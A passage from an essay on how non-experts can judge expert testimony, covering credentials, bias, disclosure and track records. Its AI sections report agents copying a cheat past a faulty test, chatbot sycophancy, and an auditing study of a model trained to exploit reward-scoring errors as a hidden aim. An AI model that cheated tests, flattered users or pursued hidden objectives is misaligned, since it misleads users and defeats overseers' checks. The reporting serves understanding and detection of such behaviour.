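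These results concern cheating rather than false beliefs, and all the tasks were of one kind. But they matter to anyone who treats agreement among agents as evidence. A manager who saw nearly every member of a team submit code that passed might take this as strong evidence that the code was right. Comparing the submissions might not reveal the copying, because differently worded answers can still come from the same source. In one experiment, Vaid found that every agent that cheated had written original code. It would be safer to collect each agent's answer before it sees the others', as with the patient who conceals the first diagnosis.

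Dissent also helped, as it does in groups of people. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, only 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. But when the record showed that the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

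## What do credentials and expert ratings show?

A manager who can't judge a team's work, or tell who copied whom, may instead ask whether its members are qualified. Qualifications fall under the third of Goldman's five sources of evidence, appraisals by meta-experts, which include the appraisals behind degrees, licences and professional posts.

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. Examiners pass trainees who have mastered what the examiners consider the field's fundamental methods and who know, or at least believe, what the examiners consider its basic facts. A diploma records the examiners' agreement, so a novice can consult it decades later without meeting them.

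Relying on credentials can raise the same problems as counting experts. If examiners fail every student who rejects a field's main theory, nearly everyone with the degree will accept the theory, whether it is true or false. A novice can then learn little about the theory's truth from the agreement among qualified people, because that agreement mostly reflects how the examiners mark.

### What a degree establishes

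A degree shows that its holder trained for some years, learned a set of methods and once satisfied established members of the field. Credentials like this are most useful for ruling out pretenders. Suppose 95% of a country's competent engineers hold a licence, and 20% of its incompetent ones do too. If a novice is initially 50% confident that an engineer is competent, learning that the engineer has a licence raises that to 83% (a likelihood ratio of 4.75), and learning that the engineer lacks one lowers it to 6% (a likelihood ratio of 1/16). Lacking a licence is therefore much stronger evidence than holding one. A missing credential can still mislead, as with Ramanujan, who had no degree when he did some of his best work.

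If both rivals hold the licence, it gives no reason to prefer either. A novice might still compare the reputations of the institutions that trained them, but this usually favours one serious contender over another only slightly.

Examinations also tend to leave out the questions on which experts disagree. Examiners can mark an answer only if they agree on what the right answer is, so they mostly test settled matters. Two economists who disagree about a tax may well have given the same answers in their final exams, in which case their results won't help a novice choose between them.

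Credentials can also go out of date. Grundmann points out that they mainly show past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. A high citation count may be weak evidence that a paper's author is right, because researchers often cite a paper for being controversial or for surveying the field. A reviewer may also recommend a paper for publication because they think it important and well argued, without thinking it true.

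### Who certifies the certifiers?

A patient who trusts a doctor because of a medical degree is trusting the medical school. The patient might trust the school because an official body accredits it, and trust that body because the government appointed respected doctors to run it. Each of these reasons relies on another group of supposed experts. Plato's argument in the *Charmides* applies at every step, since it seems to take medical knowledge to tell whether an accrediting body knows any medicine.

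Members of a group can also vouch for one another. Some physicists who reject the theory of relativity run their own journals and post papers on their own website, viXra, which is the name of the mainstream site arXiv spelt backwards. Collins and Thorne (2026) observe in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that non-scientists cannot tell these journals from regular ones by looking at them. A novice who checked an author's publications and citations there might find nothing wrong.

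Grundmann thinks laypeople face a similar circle whenever they rely on agreement among experts, because they must first know who the experts are. He proposes that they trust science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits only people with training or talent, excludes no position or method in advance, makes its members compete and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople can know this about science in general, so they may treat any member of the scientific community as at least a minimal expert, unless they learn that these standards have broken down, as they did in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko.

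This helps only if laypeople have reason to believe that science works this way. They have some, since newspapers report scientific frauds and scientists often attack one another's results in public. Laypeople will find it much harder to learn how strictly a particular department selects its staff. The solution also helps little with lawyers, builders and other experts outside science. Goldman would end the regress with experts whose successes novices have checked for themselves, and who then train others (discussed in the section on track records).

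Psychotherapy may be a field in which credentials were never based on demonstrated success. In *House of Cards* (1994), the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that therapists with doctorates and licences got no better results than people with much less training. Goldman calls this critique devastating and concludes that the expertise of mental health professionals is very much in doubt, despite the importance they attach to credentials.

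If patients improve equally with licensed therapists and with less trained ones, therapy may be helping both groups, and Dawes did not claim that it was useless. But patients then cannot use a licence to tell which therapist will help them more, because the examiners, however honest and strict, tested candidates on things that made no difference to patients. The licence may still be useful if it gives patients somewhere to complain.

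Dawes's evidence is more than 30 years old, so it cannot show how well today's therapists do. But it does suggest a question novices can ask about any credential: has anyone compared the results of people who hold it with those of people who don't?

### Experts without certificates

People without credentials can also know a great deal. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout reached the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government's scientists knew about radiation, but local farmers knew much more about how sheep behaved on those hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne made the case famous, and Collins and Evans re-examined it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They proposed classifying people by what they had learned from experience, whether or not they had certificates. They found that this sometimes supported giving the public a larger part in technical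 decisions, and sometimes a smaller one.

Their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) arranges knowledge of a specialist field in five levels, which *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes, summarises:

1. Beer-mat knowledge consists of isolated facts. Knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player.
2. Popular understanding includes some grasp of what the facts mean, but is reliable only for settled science.
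3. Primary source knowledge comes from reading the field's own papers. The reader may not know which of them matter to people in the field.
4. Interactional expertise is command of the field's language and reasoning without the ability to practise it.
5. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

People usually get from the third level to the fourth by talking to practitioners for a long time. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper challenging the standard design of their detectors. One of the physicists remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. An outsider who had read the paper carefully and checked that the author was a professor would have had little reason to dismiss it.

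Collins and Evans also distinguish several ways of judging experts, which they call meta-expertise:

| Kind of meta-expertise | What the judge relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Ordinary knowledge of people and institutions | Trusting an astronomer over an astrologer |
| Local discrimination | Experience of particular people or organisations | Residents who know that a factory's owners have misled them before |
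| Technical connoisseurship | Long acquaintance with the results of a skill | An art critic who cannot paint |
| Downward discrimination | Greater expertise in the same field | A professor marking a student's essay |
| Referred expertise | Expertise in a comparable field | The manager of one large physics project assessing another |

Aristotle's householder would count as a connoisseur of houses. Goldman's novice usually has only the first two kinds, which work best for judging obvious frauds and people with a known history. Neither would have helped anyone assess the professor's paper.

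### A sociologist among the physicists

The idea of interactional expertise grew out of a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat about individuals, but thought that a community could not develop a language for a practice unless some of its members took part in it. There would be no language of tennis without tennis players, but someone who has never held a racket can learn the language from them.

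Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the boldest version of this idea the strong interactional hypothesis. It holds that an interactional expert can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner.

They test it with imitation games, based on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group questions a real member and an outsider pretending to be one, then tries to tell which is which. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people spend their lives listening to sighted people talk, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

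Collins took the test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972 and spent much of his time with them from the mid-1990s, but he could not do their calculations or build their equipment. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two thought that Collins was the physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006.

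The experiment was small, with nine judges comparing one pair of people, and the questions did not require Collins to calculate anything. But the result is hard to explain if only people who can do physics can talk about it fluently.

In 2015 Collins ran a more elaborate version with eight new questions. This time other physicists and social scientists answered too, and people with different backgrounds scored each anonymous answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32.

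| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

When specialists marked the answers, the astronomers and astrophysicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, and much worse than Collins, who had no physics degree. A novice who went by credentials would have ranked the astronomers and astrophysicists above Collins. No physicist knows all of physics well, so a novice has to check whether a physics doctorate is in the right specialty.

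The last column shows that the two lay markers gave everyone about the same score, with Collins the highest. Other scientists were not much better as markers. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One clearly preferred the specialists' answers, but the other gave marks of 19, 18, 19 and 17, which Collins describes as close to random. There were too few markers for the exact figures to mean much, but they suggest that a rating's reliability depends on how well the rater knows that particular specialty.

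The test also showed that Collins's knowledge was out of date. On a question about building detectors underground, he thought the physicists had made a mistake. After many enquiries, he learned that his own answer had been correct ten years earlier. A degree certificate does not show whether its holder's knowledge is still current.

Collins had also lost his sense of whom to take seriously, which he found harder to replace. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper presenting new evidence. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that the paper still passed arXiv's automated screening. He calls the missing skill "domain-specific discrimination," meaning the non-technical knowledge that specialists use to judge one another.

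Outsiders sometimes have to make such judgments too. In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that the expensive new detectors were a waste of money. Collins thinks that politicians in this position can only follow the mainstream institutions of science. This is close to Grundmann's advice and open to the same doubts.

### Objections to the classification

Sheila Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that political and legal institutions help to decide what counts as relevant expertise. In a dispute over contaminated sheep, who the experts are depends on whether the dispute is about radiation or farming, and no table of expertise can settle which it is. Collins and Evans had tried to keep politics and expertise apart by arguing that citizens have political rights in a decision whether or not they have any expertise. That argument answers the worry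 that experts will take over politics, but it doesn't help a novice work out which field a mixed question belongs to.

Other critics doubt that talk can replace practice. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience tended to understand a field better. Collins and Evans reply that people who spend more time around a practice also hear more talk about it, so the finding does not show whether the experience or the talk helped.

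The same difficulty affects Collins and Evans's own hypothesis, which they admit is hard to prove or disprove. Supporters can say that an outsider who fails an imitation game had not talked to enough practitioners, and critics can suspect that one who passes has some hidden practical experience. Collins and Evans expected their experiments with blind people to show where the hypothesis failed, and were surprised when it held up. They now think it needs modifying for people born with conditions that affect early brain development.

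They also worry that if their supporters start calling themselves interactional experts without independent evidence, the label will become one more credential that nobody has checked.

### Examining a machine

Developers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers, and a high score works much like a credential. It has the same weakness when the answers only record what the examiners believe, because a system that answered correctly where the examiners were wrong would lose marks. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case its score is no better evidence of expertise than that of Croce's ski instructor, who had memorised 10,000 answers.

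Some benchmarks avoid the first problem because the examiners learned the answers in another way. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against a group of generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

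This is better evidence than most human credentials provide, because it compares the candidate with its rivals on the task itself. It also helps with the novice's question. Suppose the system and a physician disagree about a case like the very hard ones, and exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, it is the system about 90% of the time:

(0.83 × 0.64) / (0.83 × 0.64 + 0.17 × 0.36) ≈ 0.90

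The figure is about 82% for the emergency cases. If the two tend to fail on the same cases, the system's advantage in the remaining cases is even larger.

A patient should be more careful in applying these numbers, because real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly, and want treatment as well as a diagnosis. The physicians were also generalists, while a patient with a baffling illness would probably see a specialist. The result still matters, but these differences limit what a patient can conclude from the score.

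The example also shows that examiners could certify a system better than any of them, provided they can check its answers. An examiner who could not have made a diagnosis may still learn from a later biopsy whether it was right, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof that no human could have found. Examiners cannot check answers this way when the outcome will take decades to emerge or when, as with many policy questions, nobody can tell afterwards which advice was best.

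Developers can use other AI models to rate answers, but then someone has to check that those models rate well. One way is to give a model answers whose quality specialists already know and see whether it can tell good from bad, as the gravitational-wave physicists could but the two social scientists could not. A model that passes is probably a useful rater for similar questions. It is less trustworthy on questions too hard for the specialists, especially since models tend to share one another's mistakes.

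Audits certify the developer rather than the answers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large companies building the most advanced models, starting in 2028. Such an audit is more like inspecting a medical school than examining its graduates. It can reveal careless procedures that no exam would detect, but it will not tell a user whether to believe a particular answer. The public will also face the same problem in choosing which auditors to trust, because it will have to judge their competence before any has much of a record.

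### Fluent in every field

Collins needed years of conversation to sound like a gravitational-wave physicist, and he learned a good deal of the physics along the way. A language model is fluent in nearly every field, including those in which it makes frequent mistakes. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) complains that ChatGPT stated fabrications as fluently as facts. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not seem to exist, two were other people's books with altered titles, and another had the wrong date and a mistake in its title.

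Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but readers still can't tell from their fluency where the remaining ones are. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues suggest in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the easy flow of conversation with a chatbot may itself create unwarranted trust.

Collins and Thorne think the trouble arises because language models learn mainly from written text, whereas scientists at the frontier of a field decide what to take seriously largely by talking to one another in small groups. On the five-level scale, learning from text would give models an enormous amount of primary source knowledge. This knowledge works well on settled matters, and every model that Collins and Thorne asked whether vaccines cause autism correctly answered no. They expect models to do worse on questions that nobody has written about.

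To test this, Collins and Thorne changed a famous puzzle about a game show. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat. In April 2025, all 20 models on the panel advised switching, and none considered that the goat might be worth more. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted did.

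The contrast is striking but somewhat exaggerated. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, including one-word answers of "yes" and "no" that didn't mention goats. They also predicted that models would soon solve the puzzle because people would write about it. They may be right, but this prediction lets them attribute any later success to the new text rather than to better reasoning.

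Collins and Thorne also said that models had reached the level of PhD students in searching the literature but not in original thought. This claim is now out of date, since AI systems have proved theorems that no human had proved. Collins and Thorne do allow that computers can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set puzzles. They might put mathematics in that category, but then the exception would include some of the most difficult intellectual work people do.

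Models may also be able to learn some of what experts know but have never written down. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novices learned to respond to students' mistakes using either a framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with expert tutors or guidance that a language model had written. As the title indicates, the model explained the tutors' skill better than the tutors had. This counts against the idea that such knowledge passes only between people who spend time together, though in some cases the model had first studied expert tutors' real conversations with students.

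The gap between talking about a practice and doing it matters more in some fields than in others. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, grant that the line between interactional and contributory expertise blurs when the practice itself consists of language. A chatbot that writes a working program has done some programming, and a user who knows nothing about code can run the program to see whether it works. But describing a surgical operation flawlessly is not performing one, and the user may have no way to find out whether the procedure a chatbot describes would work on a patient.

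## When do an expert's interests justify discounting the testimony?

A patient who cannot tell whether an operation would work may still be able to find out whether the surgeon earns more by performing it. Goldman lists experts' interests and biases as the fourth of his five sources of evidence, and he thinks information about them is often among the easiest for a novice to get.

Goldman's rule is that a novice may put more trust in the expert who seems unbiased if the novice has excellent evidence that a bias affects one expert, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for preferring either of them. He takes this from the common-sense view that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's word counts for less.

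The last condition makes the rule a tiebreaker, so it doesn't settle cases where the expert with the financial interest also has the better record. A patient might sensibly prefer a surgeon who profits from operating to a disinterested one who is usually wrong.

An expert can be biased without lying. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire in one type of civil suit. This witness has an economic reason to testify strongly, because being hired again depends on performing well, but may sincerely believe all of the testimony. That makes the bias harder to expose, because a cross-examiner has no lie to find.

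A bias can also affect a whole field. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Goldman also mentions feminist epistemologists' argument that a field which excludes some viewpoints may overlook relevant evidence. If both experts come from such a field, the rule doesn't help a layperson choose between them, and their colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts outside the field may point out the bias, but they may be competing for the same money.

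### How much to discount

A novice who discounts an expert's testimony because the expert has a motive for giving it is treating the testimony as weaker evidence, not as false. Drug companies, for example, have a financial motive to say that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work.

An invented example shows how much an expert's interests can weaken their testimony. One expert is unbiased and right about 80% of claims. A second earns a fee for endorsing claims, and so endorses nearly all the true ones and many of the false ones. A third always endorses whatever the client wants. Before hearing from any of them, the novice thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true.

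| Expert | Endorses true claims | Endorses false claims | Confidence that a claim is true if the expert endorses it | Confidence that a claim is false if the expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Biased towards endorsing | 95% | 60% | 61% | 89% |
| Always endorses | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

A novice should still give the biased expert's endorsement some weight. This expert's rejection is stronger evidence than the unbiased expert's, because it goes against the biased expert's interest. If the biased expert endorses a claim and the unbiased one rejects it, the novice should be only 28% confident that the claim is true, assuming the two experts are independent. This agrees with Goldman's rule.

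If the rival has an equally strong bias in the other direction, the two opinions cancel out and the novice is back at 50%. This is common. Jurors at the Read trial could suspect both crash specialists, since each testified for one side, and both camps in the climate dispute accuse each other of being influenced by money (a later section covers this). Goldman accepts that both experts often have compromising interests, but thinks a novice may still use the difference if one interest is clearly stronger.

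### Who paid for the study?

Goldman's main evidence is a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose that the nonprofit reports were always right and that the company-sponsored reports covered equally good drugs. Then 62% of the drugs would have deserved to avoid an unfavourable conclusion, but 95% avoided one in the company reports. Learning that a company's report had cleared a drug should therefore raise a reader's confidence in it only slightly, from 62% to 65%.

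But the companies may have chosen better drugs to study. A company that expects a drug to look bad may not pay for a report, so the reports it does sponsor could be both favourable and accurate. The reports were also economic analyses, so they do not show that companies distort clinical trials.

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

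Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. The industry studies did about as well on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who ignored the funding and examined the methods might therefore trust the industry study more. This is a good argument for Goldman's cue, because knowing who funded a study can tell a reader something that even a fairly careful reading of the methods can miss. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their own results less often, so a reader may do better to rely on the results than on the conclusions, although the results favoured the sponsor too.

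### Experts who know which side hired them

Studies of funding cannot easily show whether money changes experts' opinions or goes to experts who already agree with the funder. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, describes an experiment that separates these two possibilities. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of sexually violent offenders. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

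The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an elaborate deception. The experts attended a two-day workshop on the tests they would use, then returned weeks later to meet a real attorney and score the offenders' risk, without knowing that everyone had the same four files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if the scores followed a bell curve, a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Not every expert showed the bias, and Murrie thinks most people in the field try to be objective.

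Later experiments have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses' credibility to evaluate a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Each person worked for the defence, for the court, or for lawyers on the prosecution's side. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement. A structured method that intelligence analysts use to compare rival explanations did not reduce this bias.

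Just over half of these participants were still students, and none expected to testify, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced witnesses than Murrie's. A jury can handle a bias in what experts emphasise more easily than a bias in their conclusions. If each side's expert stresses the evidence that helps that side, jurors who listen to both may hear most of the evidence.

### Biases that nobody pays for

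A novice can often find out who is paying an expert, but the expert's political and moral beliefs are harder to discover. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places that had the death penalty. Most (68%) would evaluate defendants in capital cases for the defence, the prosecution or the court, while 20% would refuse all such cases. Another eighteen (9%) would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Among those eighteen, average support for the death penalty was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone.

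A juror who learns that the defence is paying a psychologist may blame the fee for an opinion that the psychologist would have given for free. Experts who opposed the death penalty were more likely to refuse every case, so the experts whom jurors hear may support it more than the profession does, and jurors would not discover this by asking about fees.

Some biases do not come from interests or ideology. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, finding no evidence of bias in an expert is a poor reason to think the expert is unbiased. Goldman's rule still holds, because it only compares two experts, and biases common to people in general give no reason to prefer either. But these biases limit how much the novice should trust the expert they choose.

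### When disclosure backfires

Many professions require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest, which should give novices the evidence they need to apply Goldman's rule. But *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes experiments in which disclosure left people worse off.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in 2005 in which volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a value. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the volunteers' guesses were accurate suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high suggested an average of $20.16 if the volunteers didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if they did.

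After disclosure, the volunteers' guesses were about $2.50 further from the advice than before, but the advice had risen by $4. The volunteers made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more. An experiment with house prices had similar results.

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Some advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice. Others may feel less obliged to be fair once they have disclosed the conflict, and in a follow-up study people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

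Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would gain only if the person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it without revealing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice. When they revealed it, 81% did, although people said they trusted the advice less. Refusing would then have looked like an accusation and openly denied the adviser a prize. People resisted better when they learned of the conflict from someone else, chose in private or had time to think.

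*The paradox of disclosure*, a review by Sunita Sah, adds that disclosing a bias can increase trust by drawing attention to the adviser's expertise. In one experiment, about 450 men watched a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer. The share who chose surgery was 65%, but it was 74% when the surgeon also admitted to a bias towards surgery.

Other researchers have found that disclosure works when advisers have reputations to protect or their listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor who overprescribes a drug usually believes in it, and patients rarely learn what the right advice would have been. This is a reasonable objection, though Cain is defending his own earlier experiments. The article accurately reports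 no conflicts of interest, because disclosure forms do not cover a researcher's wish to have been right. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Most of these experiments gave people only one adviser. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people who heard from two, one with a conflict of interest and one without, did give less weight to the conflicted advice. But this seemed to happen only if both pieces of advice came at the same time, the biased advice was clearly biased, and people knew that one adviser was biased and the other was not. These conditions are close to Goldman's own, and they seldom hold in ordinary life.

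### What could bias an AI system?

An AI system's developer, rather than the system itself, earns money from its answers. A user can find out who owns a chatbot, whether the owner sells advertising, and how the chatbot compares the owner's products with a rival's. These interests matter little on most questions, such as the date of a battle, because the company wouldn't profit from a wrong answer. But companies also profit when users come back, and that interest could affect almost any answer.

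Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, serves this interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including some that are now old, such as GPT-4o, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

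Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, so developers may have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

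*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that raters in RLHF may reward answers that agree with them. It also measures sycophancy in three ways: whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. A model might do well on one measure and badly on another, so a single sycophancy score may mislead.

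Users can test for some of this themselves. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a test that starts with multiple-choice questions a model reliably answers correctly. The researchers then state wrong opinions and count how many questions the model now gets wrong. All three models tested gave wrong answers more often when the opinion came up over several rounds of conversation than when it came up once.

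A user can ask a chatbot the same question in two new conversations, hinting at opposite opinions. If each answer agrees with its hint, at least one is wrong, and the user can tell this without knowing anything about the subject. Murrie's experiment was essentially the same, but it needed a workshop, an attorney and a cover story because human experts, unlike a chatbot without access to earlier conversations, remember what they said last time.

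The test detects only biases that change with the user. A model that always favoured its developer's products would give the same answer both times, and so might one that had acquired some other aim in training. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied whether investigators could find such an aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in RLHF, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded with the help of the training data and the model's internal workings. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed.

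One team's failure is weak evidence, and an accidental aim may be easier or harder to find than one that researchers planted. But the result suggests that users would have to rely on auditors with inside access, who may have interests of their own. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that before the American mortgage crisis, companies could hire and fire the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, and Murrie's results suggest that the auditor's sincerity would not remove it.

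### Comparing two AI systems

Goldman's rule requires a difference between the two experts, and AI systems with similar training may have much the same biases. When Cheng and colleagues gave the 11 models general requests for advice, all of them approved of users' actions far more often than people did. Going by The Decoder's figures, people approved 39% of the time and the models between about 77% and 94%. That range is wide enough to favour the least sycophantic model over the most sycophantic, but both have the same bias, as in Goldman's case of a biased field.

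If two chatbots disagree about whether the user was right in a quarrel, the answer that the user was wrong deserves more weight, other things being equal, because both chatbots are biased toward agreeing with the user. The same reasoning applies when a company's chatbot recommends a competitor's product. It does not help when a system's aim is hidden, because the user cannot tell which answers go against that aim.

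## Can a layperson check an expert's track record?

Someone who cannot discover a chatbot's hidden aims can still ask how often its answers have been right. Track records are the last of the five sources of evidence on Goldman's list, and he thinks they may be the best. But a novice seems unable to use them, because scoring an economist's past answers requires knowing which ones were right, and a novice has no opinions about economics worth using. Scoring people against one's own opinions is called direct calibration, and only another expert can do it.

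### Waiting for the answer

Goldman's solution is that the novice only has to know the answer afterwards. An esoteric claim can become exoteric in time, as with the Santa Fe eclipse. If someone repeatedly makes claims that novices can check only later, and those claims keep turning out to be right, the novices can infer that this person has some way of knowing that they themselves lack, even if they never find out what it is.

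Repairs provide the same kind of evidence, because the owner of a broken machine can see whether it works again. Goldman adds that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. This comparison is important in medicine, where one patient's recovery is not enough to tell whether the treatment made a difference.

Some successes are much harder to achieve by guessing than others. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not. If an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a guesser is right 50% of the time, the expert is only 1.6 times as likely to get a given answer right. With 1,000 equally plausible answers, the same 80% success rate makes the expert 800 times as likely to be right, so a correct answer is much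 stronger evidence of expertise.

Goldman admits that novices can get this evidence only occasionally. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' past cases. Even a full list of the crashes that Welcher and Wolfe had analysed would not have helped the Read jury much unless someone had independently established what happened in each one.

### From proven experts to their pupils

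Checking a few experts' records may give novices reason to trust many other people. If novices have verified that certain experts are good, and those experts train others, Goldman thinks it plausible that the trainees have similar knowledge and methods. Novices can also ask the verified experts who else is competent. The chain of certifiers then ends with experts whose records novices have checked. For example, a patient can trust a medical school because its teachers, or their teachers, cured people.

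The inference weakens as the chain of teachers and pupils gets longer. If each generation passes its skill to 90% of its pupils, and nobody tests the results, only 59% of the fifth generation of pupils will have it. Goldman notes that some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards, so novices should also find out about the training.

Teachers may also pass on beliefs that their successes never tested. An astronomer who predicts eclipses perfectly may teach students how to predict them, along with a theory of how the universe began. The astronomer's correct predictions are good evidence that the students can predict eclipses, but much weaker evidence for the theory.

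### Luck, easy questions and vague claims

A perfect record can be worthless as evidence of expertise. If 1,024 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. A novice who hears only about that person will be impressed, but should ask how many others tried.

A perfect record is weaker evidence of skill when fewer of the people making predictions are skilled. Suppose 1,024 fund managers each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Ten managers are right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing. On average, 3.5 of the skilled managers and one of the guessers will have perfect records, so a manager with a perfect record is about 78% likely to be skilled. With only one skilled manager, the likelihood would be about 26%. Ten more predictions from each manager would expose nearly all the lucky guessers.

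A fraudster can manufacture a perfect track record. He emails 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and half that it will fall. He then emails only those who received the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has seen him be right ten times in a row.

Honest records can mislead too. A forecaster in Cairo who predicts dry weather every day will nearly always be right. Conversely, Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who attempts only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Novices should therefore compare experts on the same questions, or compare each expert with a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today".

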